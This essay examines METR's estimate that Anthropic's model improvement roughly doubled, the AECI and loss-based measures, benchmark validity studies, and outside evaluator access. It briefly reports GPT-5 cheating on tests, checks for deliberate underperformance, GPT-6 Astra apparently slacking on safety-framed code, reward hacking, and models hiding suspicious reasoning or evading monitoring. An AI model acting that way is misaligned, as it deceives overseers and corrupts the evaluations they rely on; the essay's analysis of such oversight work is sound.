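OpenAI's records show how often AI agents finish jobs for its researchers, but not whether those agents make the next model arrive sooner. METR investigated that question at Anthropic and concluded in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (published 5 November 2026) that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI.

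People who argue about this finding often disagree about different claims. Scores on an index could rise faster without the models' abilities improving faster, and abilities could improve faster for reasons unrelated to AI-assisted research.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR's staff held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, headcount, AI use and the computing power used to train models. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

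The central number comes from the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic adapted Epoch AI's software and feeds it scores for about 300 models on hundreds of benchmarks. Most of the models come from Epoch's public data, but most of the benchmarks are internal to Anthropic. Few scores link the internal benchmarks to the public ones, so a model's AECI score is not directly comparable with its score on Epoch's index.

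On the AECI, Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At the old rate, the past year's progress would have taken about two years. METR's overall estimate, which also draws on the interviews and other internal data, is a speed-up of about 2 times, though METR would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up.

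METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. This makes it less likely that the assessors found an acceleration because they expected one.

### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its broad conclusions and say which ones depended on redacted material.

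Anthropic's redactions affect the AECI estimate least, because METR could publish the growth rate and its margin of error. The explanation for the speed-up and the outlook for the next year depend much more on the redacted material. METR reports no sign of a serious bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months. But METR's view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information, and Anthropic redacted the analysis of them, so outsiders cannot judge whether the last change was justified.

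METR adds that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that neither its own researchers nor Anthropic's were sure how to fit it together. It acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defends the redactions in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argues that the details are commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster. That is a reasonable defence if the speed-up is real, but it also means that Anthropic will want to publish less of the evidence for METR's explanation as that evidence gets stronger.

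An earlier case shows how much a public summary can leave out. In a public report in August, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research substantially, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version, which gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also called a factor above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's own leading indicators. Nobody can measure research speed precisely enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2, but readers of the public version learned only that the factor was below two.

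In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low. METR also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

### A slow start or a fast finish

The 1.9 figure is a ratio of two growth rates, so unusually slow growth in the first period would raise it, as would fast growth in the second. When METR varied its methods, it got ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

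The choice of starting date is one reason for the spread. On Epoch's public index, the best models' rate of improvement nearly doubled in April 2024. METR's first period starts a month earlier, so almost all of it falls after that increase. Starting in 2023 would have added slower months to the baseline for the field as a whole and made the recent speed-up look larger.

Anthropic's history may differ from the field's, however. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warning that the company's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually low. A company that falls behind and then catches up will seem to accelerate even if the field does not. Suppose the leading developer gains 15 points a year throughout, while a rival gains 12 a year for 19 months and falls almost 5 points behind. If the rival catches up over the next year, it gains nearly 20 points in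 that year, about 1.6 times its old rate.

When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell from 1.9 to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The same pattern would appear if Anthropic had been catching up with other developers. As a rough check, Anthropic's public scores from Epoch rose from 130 points with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 to 146.9 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. That is about 13.5 points a year, while the best models from any developer were gaining about 15. This difference is too small to explain the drop in the ratio, at least on Epoch's mix of benchmarks.

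The result also depends on models that nobody outside Anthropic can use. The company's technical document for Claude Haiku 5.5 had put the speed-up at 1.7, and the newer unreleased models raised it to 1.9. Mowshowitz concedes that anyone who looks only at public models can still argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at the same pace. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three recent unreleased models, which finished training in July, August–September and September–October.

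Leaving out internal models would hide the most recent progress, since research gains reach them first. But if they are included, the dates have to be comparable. If a chart used release dates for old models and end-of-training dates for new ones, and release usually came three months after training ended, a year's progress would appear to take nine months, and a true ratio of 1.4 would look like 1.9.

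Anthropic's scores have very probably been rising faster since October 2025. Whether they are rising twice as fast is much less certain, because the second period lasts only a year and includes few models.

### From a faster index to faster-growing ability

Anthropic's index, the AECI, probably favours the skills in which AI has recently improved most. Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, could not get a clear explanation of why it differs from Epoch's index. Todd's best guess is that the AECI contains more programming and agent tasks, while high-level mathematics has more influence on Epoch's index. Todd therefore focuses more on the AECI, because programming matters more for speeding up AI research. A sceptic can accept the same guess and conclude that the AECI provides little evidence about other abilities.

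METR shares some of this doubt and warns that the acceleration might be limited to tasks that a program or language model can grade, according to Chan and Huamani in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. But METR also found that growth in the AECI had sometimes understated growth in real-world effects, so the index could err in either direction. Naam's comparison with records from OpenAI and Google suggests that the index overstates progress, though those records come from other companies' models. As with every such scale, a ten-point rise need not mean the same gain in ability everywhere on the index.

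Pretraining loss can be used to check progress without benchmark tasks. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in a text. Testers then give it text it has not seen and record the probability p it assigns to each actual next token. The loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average of −ln p, so a lower number means better predictions.

On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published losses for the company's models in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. On OpenAI's own code, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A recent model with a loss of about 0.76 began solving open mathematical problems one after another. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, these models typically gave the correct token a probability of 37%, 40% and 47%, respectively.

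The losses of OpenAI's models fell steeply in 2026, and a changed mix of benchmarks cannot explain that. But loss is a poor guide to how much overall progress has sped up. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that it barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. During that time OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which were much more capable, but little of that improvement came from better pretraining. Someone who measured progress by loss alone would conclude that OpenAI made almost no progress for most of three years and then improved suddenly.

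The flat stretch may also be partly an artefact. Mowshowitz reports a concern that OpenAI did not correct for a change in how GPT-4o splits text into tokens. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so this change could have hidden some earlier progress and made the later fall look more sudden. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the whole curve is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible, because OpenAI had only a small amount of unseen text.

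On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer also published the company's losses, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that an internal model dated November had a much lower loss than its predecessors and a clearly higher capability score than Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best public model. This is consistent with continued fast progress, but it is not necessarily new evidence, because the model may be the one METR already knew about from its training run in September and October.

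Together, the index and the losses make it likely that models are improving faster at programming and predicting text. Neither can show that models are improving faster at work that requires judgement.

### How much of it is AI's doing

METR argues partly by elimination that AI is the main cause. It had expected research to get harder as the easy ideas ran out, so a large speed-up would require some input to grow much faster than before. METR is confident that training compute did not, but staff use of AI grew enormously, and interviews and surveys were consistent with AI doubling the pace.

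The surveys are weak evidence on their own. In informal Slack polls, users of the best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. A few months earlier, staff using Claude Mythos 5 had reported half that gain. METR gives the polls very little weight, because people answered quickly and speeding up individual employees does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. In the formula from the previous section, a 12-fold increase in output per person doubles the pace of research if s is 0.28. A slightly different s would give a quite different speed-up, so the polls cannot establish that AI doubled the pace.

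Ruling out other causes shows that AI caused the speedup only if the list of other causes is complete. Companies can also speed up by spending more on staff, experiments and training data, or by finding one very good idea. METR saw data on headcount and progress in several areas of research, and it thinks causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025. Its 80% figure applies to October 2026, when it thinks AI's contribution had grown.

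The figure leaves a wide range for AI's effect. A simple way to calculate it is:

AI speed-up = 1 + AI's share × (overall speed-up − 1)

| Overall speed-up | If AI's share is 50% | If AI's share is 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.15 | 1.24 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 2 | 2.6 |

If the causes multiply each other's effects, 80% of a doubling is a factor of 2^0.8, or about 1.7. The AI Futures Project based its November forecast on this figure. Every entry in the table is compatible with METR's range and its view that AI caused at least half of the speed-up. The lowest entry would mean that AI has had about the effect Greenblatt expected, while the highest would mean that Anthropic's research already runs more than twice as fast as it would without AI.

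OpenAI explains its own acceleration differently. Pachocki attributes the steep fall in loss in 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and a smaller part to automation. AI did contribute meaningfully to the design of the most recent models. The two companies may both be right, since they measured different things and may have worked differently. But if Pachocki is right, progress can accelerate sharply without AI being the main cause, so METR's explanation needs more evidence than the claim that progress accelerated.

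Popst makes a similar point about timing in an Alignment Forum comment. Epoch's index began rising faster in 2024, at least 18 months before Popst thinks AI coding tools made anyone at the leading companies faster. Popst suggests the index rose faster because developers were expanding expensive new methods from a very low base. Spending on such a method can grow tenfold when it starts at 1% of the budget, but not when it has reached half, so the resulting burst of progress would be temporary.

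METR's finding about training compute counts against the simplest version of this idea for Anthropic in 2026, but it does not rule out a burst from better training tasks or data, which need not use more compute. McCandlish agrees that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research but says it is hard to tell by how much. For now, the public evidence suggests that AI probably accounts for much of the speed-up, but the 80% figure is a judgement that only METR and Anthropic can examine.

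### The part played by better algorithms

On 4 December, McCandlish said that much of the recent gain in capabilities had come from algorithmic progress, not only from more compute, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. Algorithmic progress means finding methods that get more ability out of the same amount of compute. McCandlish still considers compute an important foundation of AI research. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations each, including some that were the most capable models available at the time.

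In *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, Ho and colleagues estimated that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, matching a model that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 1.7 × 10^25 next year and 10^25 in about 15 months. If efficiency gains came twice as fast, the tenfold reduction would take less than eight months.

Such estimates require knowing how much compute developers used, which most of them keep secret. McCandlish says outsiders have typically overestimated Anthropic's compute. Overestimating a model's training compute by a factor of five would miss nearly 11 months of efficiency gains at the sixfold annual rate. Overestimating by the same factor every year would not affect the estimated growth rate, but if the factor grew, progress in algorithms would look slower than it was.

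This fits METR's finding that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up, but it does not show who found the better algorithms. Human researchers improved efficiency for years before AI could help, so the sixfold rate partly reflects what they can do without it.

### Which models a limit would stop

The choice of measure matters in practice if developers agree to slow down. Pachocki proposes common limits based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would promise not to pass a limit until they met a concrete milestone for understanding and monitoring their models. He expects new transformative capabilities at losses of about 0.68 to 0.70, but does not know what they will be.

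Kaplan welcomes the data and objects to relying on the loss. Reinforcement learning can greatly improve a model without changing its pretraining loss. From Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet the loss was almost the same, while the AECI score rose from 130 to 140. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models:

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
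| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Two rules could both be presented as restraining the most advanced models and still stop different ones. A limit at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the strongest of the four, while a limit at 140 points on the AECI would have stopped o1 and o3 but allowed GPT-4.5.

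A threshold based on training compute would cover yet another set of models. A threshold of 10^26 operations would exclude most of the Claude models released in 2026, and McCandlish says one at that level also missed an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Since June, Anthropic has recommended regulating from 10^25 instead, which McCandlish expects to affect Anthropic more than most developers. But if training becomes six times as efficient each year, in about 15 months developers could use less than 10^25 operations to train models as capable as those that take 10^26 today.

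Limits also change what developers do. Kaplan cites Goodhart's law, that a measure becomes less reliable once people target it. Developers who could not lower their loss further might rely more on reinforcement learning, and flawed reward schemes can teach a model to maximize its reward without doing its task. Goodhart's law also applies to a capability index, since a developer could avoid a limit by training less on the index's benchmarks or by making the model underperform on tests.

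Kaplan would therefore combine capability benchmarks with direct tests of whether models can evade monitoring, measurements of how much AI speeds up research, and outside auditors working inside the companies. Kaplan would also have developers wait before using a new model internally to build its successor. A combination of measures is harder to game than one number, but somebody still has to decide what to do when they conflict, as the loss and the AECI do for GPT-4.5.

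### What each reading predicts for 2027

If the acceleration is real and AI drives it, progress should stay fast or get faster in 2027, because each new model would help more in developing the next. Todd, quoted by Mowshowitz, extrapolates from Anthropic's internal data that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of the year. Pachocki thinks an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining, like the one OpenAI saw in mathematics, is conceivable as early as 2027.

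If Anthropic was mainly catching up, its growth should fall back towards the field's rate. If Popst is right, progress should slow at every company that has been expanding the same methods, once those methods take up a large share of its budget. If the gains are mostly in tasks that a computer can check, the index could keep rising at its new rate while agents improve much more slowly at open-ended work.

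Another year of data could distinguish some of these predictions. If the best models keep gaining 15 points a year on Epoch's index, and every five points corresponds to a doubling of the time horizon, their horizons would be eight times as long by December 2027 as they are now. They would be about 18 times as long at 1.4 times that pace, and about 50 times as long at 1.9 times. The slowest and fastest cases would differ by more than 13 points on the index, well beyond the usual uncertainty of a few points in one model's score. However, METR's ratio for Anthropic may not apply to the whole field, so a gain of about 15 points would not prove that METR was wrong about the company.

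Even if the index rose faster, that would not show why. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers publish how much of their research AI performs, how well they oversee their agents and how they allocate their computing power, and gives a first set of Anthropic's own figures. If AI's share of the research rises sharply in 2027 but models improve no faster than in 2026, the estimate of 80% will look too high. If progress speeds up along with that share while staff and computing power grow at their previous rates, the rival explanations will be much less plausible.

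## How to show what a benchmark measures

Part of the dispute over Anthropic's speed-up is whether the company's index measures research ability in general or mostly programming. This is a question of construct validity, which psychologists have studied since the 1950s because they cannot observe reasoning or openness directly and have to infer them from test results.

### Three accounts of validity, applied to a coding benchmark

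Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, compares three accounts of what makes a test valid.

Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed the nomological account of validity in 1955. On this account, researchers first set out how an ability should relate to other abilities, and a test of that ability is valid if its scores fit the pattern. The developers of a coding benchmark might predict that its scores will correlate strongly with scores on other coding tests, less strongly with scores on logic puzzles, and hardly at all with tact in conversation. They would then test many models and check whether the correlations match.

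In the causal account, which Denny Borsboom and colleagues defended in 2004, a test is valid only if the ability it is meant to measure exists and differences in that ability cause the differences in scores. To validate a programming benchmark this way, researchers would have to find what programming ability consists of inside a model and show that strengthening or weakening it changes the score. So far, they have mostly found mechanisms for narrow things, such as adding numbers or representing the Golden Gate Bridge. The causal account is still useful for spotting bad tasks. When a hidden test on SWE-bench Verified rejects correct code because a function has an unexpected name, something other than programming ability causes the failure.

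The inferential account, developed by Samuel Messick and Michael Kane, is about whether the evidence supports a particular use of the scores, and it leaves open whether the ability exists. A company that chooses a model by its coding score needs evidence that higher-scoring models write better code for that company, while a forecaster who uses the same score to predict when AI will replace programmers needs evidence that links the score to that outcome. Freiesleben objects that this account gives researchers little help in working out what "programming ability" means.

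Freiesleben prefers the nomological account for language models and turns it into a procedure. Researchers break an ability down into narrow tasks and list which other abilities it should and should not correlate with. They build a benchmark for each task and check that its questions are representative and that its scores agree with those from independent benchmarks of the same task. If people will use the score to predict success outside the test, researchers also check how well it does so. They then combine the task scores into one score for the ability and check whether, across many models, it correlates with the other abilities as expected.

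Correlations are hard to interpret when they don't match what a theory predicts. People who reason well tend to have good working memory, but some studies suggest that language models reason very well and have very poor working memory. Either the tests are faulty or a theory of human abilities doesn't fit AI, and the correlations can't show which. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmark first. That is reasonable while benchmarks are this rough, but it could keep a mistaken theory in use for a long time.

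### What the developers of 445 benchmarks did

Few developers are this thorough. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) started with 46,114 papers from six leading AI conferences between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, and a language model screened out all but 522. A team of 29 experts then read those 522 and kept the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

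| Feature of the benchmark or its paper | Share of the 445 |
|---|---|
| Definition of what the benchmark is meant to measure | 78.2% |
| Evidence or argument that it measures this | 53.4% |
| Comparison with similar benchmarks | 35.2% |
| Comparison with human results | 32.4% |
| Comparison with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Margins of error or statistical tests | 16.0% |
| Complete real-world tasks | under 10% |

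Nearly half of the definitions (47.8%) were of something whose meaning experts dispute, such as "harmlessness".

Bean and colleagues show how unrepresentative questions can mislead. Mathematics exams that ban calculators use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A benchmark that reuses those questions does not predict how well a model will do with larger numbers, on which language models perform worse.

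Bean and colleagues also assess GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems. It does well on most points, since its creators wrote new questions, tried to make them diverse and reported results over several runs. But they never analysed what kinds of mistakes models make, and models have since done much worse on new questions of the same type, probably because of contamination. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K generally valid as a test of school mathematics but are more doubtful of it as a test of logical reasoning, because the problems also require reading comprehension and nobody has separated the two.

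The review ends with a checklist for developers, which covers definitions, sampling, contamination, statistics and error analysis. A developer can complete all of it and still have an invalid benchmark, because the checklist records whether someone made a case for validity, not whether the case is right. The percentages are approximate because the experts often disagreed. When two of them read the same paper, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review.

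### Do tests with the same label agree?

The nomological account gives a check that outsiders can run without the developers' help. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared how each benchmark ranked the models. They labelled each benchmark with the concept it was supposed to measure, such as reasoning, knowledge or social bias. If the labels are accurate, two reasoning benchmarks should rank the models similarly, and a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark should agree less.

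Desai and colleagues dropped eight benchmarks because of saturation or formatting problems. Among the rest, reasoning benchmarks agreed with each other, but they agreed about as well with knowledge benchmarks. Among safety benchmarks, two tests of bias, or two tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests, often produced unrelated rankings. Because "bias" may cover several things that need not go together, Desai and colleagues do not conclude that these tests are badly made.

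How a test is scored also affected its rankings, sometimes more than its subject did. Two benchmarks' rankings were more alike when they shared a scoring format, and this effect was twice as large as that of sharing a label. When benchmarks were divided only into those that an AI model grades and all others, sharing a label no longer made their rankings more alike.

BBQ is the clearest case of a mislabeled benchmark. Developers often report it as their only test of social bias. One question mentions that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons badly. Models' rankings by BBQ accuracy turned out to resemble their rankings on reasoning tests more than their rankings on other bias tests. A developer could therefore report progress on bias when its model had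 only become better at reasoning.

The failure to separate reasoning from knowledge is harder to interpret. The 53 models ranged from very small to very large, and larger models tend to do better at everything, so reasoning and knowledge scores could rise together even if the two abilities are distinct. Shoe size and vocabulary likewise rise together among pupils aged 5 to 16, because older children have bigger feet and know more words. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not correct for model size. They also used only tasks that a model answers in a single turn, so their results do not cover agents that write and run code.

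### Taking model size out of the scores

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) uses the structured capabilities model to estimate a handful of abilities for each AI model. The estimates are based on the scores of many AI models on many tasks and each one's number of parameters, the values adjusted during training. The approach is similar to comparing schoolchildren with others of the same age.

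Kearns first corrects the scores for guessing and undoes the logistic curve:

adjusted score = ln((score − g) ÷ (1 − score))

Here g is the score from pure guessing, 25% on a test with four options. A score of 62.5% on such a test is halfway between guessing and perfection, so its adjusted value is 0. The method then fits two relationships together:

ability = w × ln(parameters) + remainder

adjusted score on a task = sum of (weight × ability) + task error

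The number w measures how much an ability grows with size, and the remainder is the part of the ability that size does not explain. The weights show how much each task depends on each ability. The task error accounts for quirks such as confusing wording, which would otherwise distort the estimated abilities.

Kearns analyzed the scores of 4,395 open models on 19 groups of questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning and language tasks. In a conventional analysis, one dominant ability had explained 72% of the variation the tasks share. In a structured model that adds model size and a logistic adjustment, two large abilities explained 41% and 36%, and a smaller one explained 14%. The smaller one mattered most on tasks that require keeping track of several steps, and only the largest models had much of it.

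Kearns concludes that the dominant ability was a stand-in for model size. But Kearns also ran a version with the logistic adjustment and without model size, and it split the variation almost identically, into 41%, 37% and 14%. The dominant ability therefore seems to have disappeared because of the logistic adjustment rather than the inclusion of model size. Including model size did improve two statistics that weigh fit against complexity, so it may still be worth doing.

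To test prediction, Kearns left out one group of questions at a time and estimated every model's abilities from the other 18 groups. Kearns then estimated the missing group's weights from the 80% of models that scored lowest on it and predicted the scores of the top 20%. Forecasters face a similar problem because they also have to predict the strongest models' scores. The average squared error on the adjusted scale was 1.16 for the structured model, 1.47 for the next-best method, and 3.56 for a prediction from model size alone.

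Abilities clearly predict better than size does. Their lead over the rival method is much less certain, and Kearns found that chance could easily explain it (p = 0.64). About 70% of the lead comes from one group of questions, on which both methods predicted poorly. A more sensitive test, which compares the two methods group by group, still gives a p-value of about 0.18 on the published errors.

The missing questions came from the same collection as the others and had the same multiple-choice format, so the experiment doesn't show that the abilities would predict scores on an unrelated benchmark. The method also needs parameter counts, which the leading companies mostly keep secret.

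Kearns disagrees with Freiesleben about starting from a theory of human abilities. Unlike AI models, people do not train on millions of test questions, and they have no parameter count that predicts their scores, so Kearns would infer the abilities from AI data instead. The drawback is that someone then has to look at each group of tasks found in the data and decide which ability it represents.

### ADeLe: rating what each question demands

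ADeLe, short for "annotated demand levels", avoids that problem by defining the abilities beforehand. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) provides rating guides for 18 demands that a question can make, including logical reasoning, understanding other people's minds, knowledge of the natural sciences, and how unusual the question is. Each demand has levels from 0 to "5 or more", with three example questions per level. A puzzle about where Sally will look for a marble that someone moved while she was away might rate 4 for understanding minds and 0 for work with numbers.

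OpenAI's GPT-4o used the guides to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. On a sample, its ratings had an average correlation of 0.86 with levels that five people had agreed on.

To measure a model's ability on one demand, Zhou and colleagues use only the questions on which no other demand has a higher level. They calculate the model's success rate at each level and fit a logistic curve to the results. The model's ability is the level at which it would succeed half the time, which is similar to how METR estimates a time horizon. For knowledge of the natural sciences, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has an ability of 4.3, based on 3,785 questions. Repeating this for all 18 demands gives the model's profile.

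The profile does not depend on how many hard questions a benchmark contains. Llama answered 62% of those 3,785 questions correctly. Repeating the 699 hardest ones 500 times would lower Llama's average below 40%, but its ability would still be 4.3.

The profile also doesn't depend on which other models took the test. The ADeLe Team criticises Epoch's capability index because its scores do depend on this. The team makes a similar objection to methods, such as Kearns's, that infer abilities from the pattern of scores. These methods miss an ability if every model in the sample has it or every model lacks it, because it then explains none of the differences between the models. That may be why three earlier studies of language models found different numbers of underlying abilities (one, two and three).

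Anyone can use the same ratings to check whether a benchmark measures what its developers say it does. The ADeLe Team did this for 14 benchmarks and calculated the overlap between the abilities each was supposed to measure and the ones it did measure. The highest overlap was 40%, for the science benchmark SciBench, and nine of the 14 had none. The standard is strict because a benchmark counts as measuring an ability well only if its questions require a range of levels of that ability. A benchmark whose questions all need the same modest amount of logic can therefore fail as a test of logic.

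For each model, Zhou and colleagues train a small program on past results to predict the model's chance of answering a question correctly. The program uses the question's ratings on the 18 demands and a rating of how hard the answer is to guess. They judge it by how often it gives a higher chance to a question the model gets right than to one it gets wrong. Guessing would score 50%. Across 15 models, the average was 82% for new questions from familiar tasks and 80% for tasks absent from the program's training. The drop of only two points suggests that the ratings capture something that carries over between tasks.

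ADeLe is the most useful of these methods for predicting how a model will do on a test it hasn't taken. Its main limitation is coverage. The first version has only text questions and no tasks comparable to a week of work on a large software project. The published results cover only models from early 2025 or before, such as OpenAI's o1. The scale has no upper limit, but the guides put everything from level 5 upwards in one category, so measuring today's best models would probably require harder questions and new levels. The ADeLe Team acknowledges that AI has advanced and has asked other researchers to help write newer versions.

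One of the 18 demands, volume, rises with the logarithm of the time a competent person needs to complete the task. The ADeLe Team considers METR's time horizon a very similar idea and argues that several demands together predict success better than time alone. This argument is consistent with the wide variation METR found among tasks of the same length, but nobody has yet rated METR's tasks on these demands and published the comparison.

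### Changing the surface of a task

A model may answer a question correctly without using the ability the question is supposed to require. Researchers can test for this by rephrasing a problem or swapping the names in it, checking that the solution still takes the same steps, and running the model on both versions. If the score falls, part of the original score depended on the wording or names. Kearns cites several studies in which edits as trivial as new names in arithmetic problems changed scores drastically.

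Researchers could rename the functions and rewrite the comments in a coding benchmark without changing the logic. OpenAI did this when it presented identical code as either safety research or capabilities research. GPT-6 Astra's score dropped, and the cause seems to have been reduced effort rather than reduced ability. A drop in score therefore shows that surface details matter, but not why.

Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, tested the view that language models only reproduce superficial patterns, such as which words tend to appear together. They described the rules of invented languages in plain English and gave no example sentences. The rules combine features that are rare or unknown in real languages, so a model that followed the usual patterns would tend to answer wrongly.

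In one set of tasks, which had an answer key, models translated into an invented language. Another set tested whether models could treat related meanings as unrelated when the rules required it. A third tested whether models were following a rule or just repeating words from the prompt. Zimmerman and colleagues collected 50 answers per rule from GPT-4o, OLMo, Llama and Qwen, and ran Qwen both with and without step-by-step reasoning. They varied the wording of nearly all the prompts in case one phrasing helped.

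At least one model clearly followed each rule, and most models followed most of the rules. The tasks were hard and the models differed widely, but some translations matched the answer key exactly. Familiar word patterns don't easily explain an exact match when they point to a different answer.

The result counts strongly against the claim that models use only superficial patterns. It doesn't show how much of any benchmark score comes from following meaning. Zimmerman and colleagues have so far reported on only some of their 14 rules, and they do not claim that the models understand language as people do. A failure on such a task would also be hard to interpret, because a model might understand the rule but be unable to apply it.

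### Valid for ranking, invalid for predicting automation

A benchmark that passes all of these checks is valid only for the uses that the checks covered. Suppose maintainers of software projects would accept half of the code that passes a coding benchmark's tests, whichever model wrote it. A model that scores 80% then produces acceptable code for 40% of the problems, and one that scores 60% does so for 30%. The benchmark ranks the two models correctly, so it is valid for choosing between them. But it is not valid for estimating the share of problems that AI can handle, because its scores are twice that share.

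That error would be easy to correct if the ratio stayed at one half, but it varied between models in METR's study with real maintainers. Even this modest use therefore needs regular checking against people's judgement.

Predicting automation takes much more evidence. Researchers would have to compare the benchmark scores of models at many levels of ability with the amount of programming that companies have handed over to AI. They can do this for past models, but the data do not exist yet for the stronger models that a forecast is about, so the forecaster has to assume that the relationship will continue. Even if it does, the score cannot help if the benchmark saturates before automation arrives.

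## Independent testing and tests that rival forecasters accept in advance

AI companies hold much of the evidence that could connect test scores with automation. OpenAI has the records of what its researchers delegate to agents, and few people outside Anthropic can run the unreleased models behind its steepest gains. Forecasters who don't trust a company's account of itself need someone outside the company to check it. Two forecasters who disagree also need a test whose result they both agree, in advance, to accept.

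### What outsiders may see and publish

A developer that writes its own report has all the evidence and decides how much to show. Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 relied heavily on internal research tests, monitoring for signs of acceleration and a staff survey. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic summarised the results but kept the underlying evidence private. METR had seen some of that evidence during other work, and did not judge whether Anthropic was right to withhold it. For a review in 2025, METR had received internal documents and written answers to its questions, and had interviewed key employees. A review like that can catch conclusions that don't follow from the evidence, but readers have to trust the reviewer about the evidence itself.

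An outside tester who only runs the finished model misses things that its developer knows. For example, if the developer trained the model to keep suspicious thoughts out of its written reasoning, a tester who finds nothing wrong in that reasoning learns very little. Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, METR therefore asked the company to complete an "assurance checklist". METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that its test results were not misleading. METR also used AI to review GPT-5's reasoning. The review revealed many cases of cheating but suggested that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. A checklist takes little effort, but METR largely had to trust OpenAI's answers. OpenAI's communications and legal staff also had to approve METR's report before it was published.

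Anthropic went much further in October 2026. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR staff received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and company practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can dispute these in public without revealing the redacted material.

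Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) justifies the arrangement by saying that some of the relevant information is commercially sensitive or would help malicious actors, so the company shows it to evaluators, who then publish reasoned conclusions. Readers must still take a lot on trust, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment of its speed-up showed three weeks later. An evaluator who cannot see a model's architecture will also find it harder to tell whether a gain came from a better design, better data or more computing power.

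Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for evaluators, with METR in the highest and fewer rights for those in the lower two. Evaluators in the middle tier can publish without Anthropic's approval, subject to redactions they can challenge. Those in the lowest tier, including the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish.

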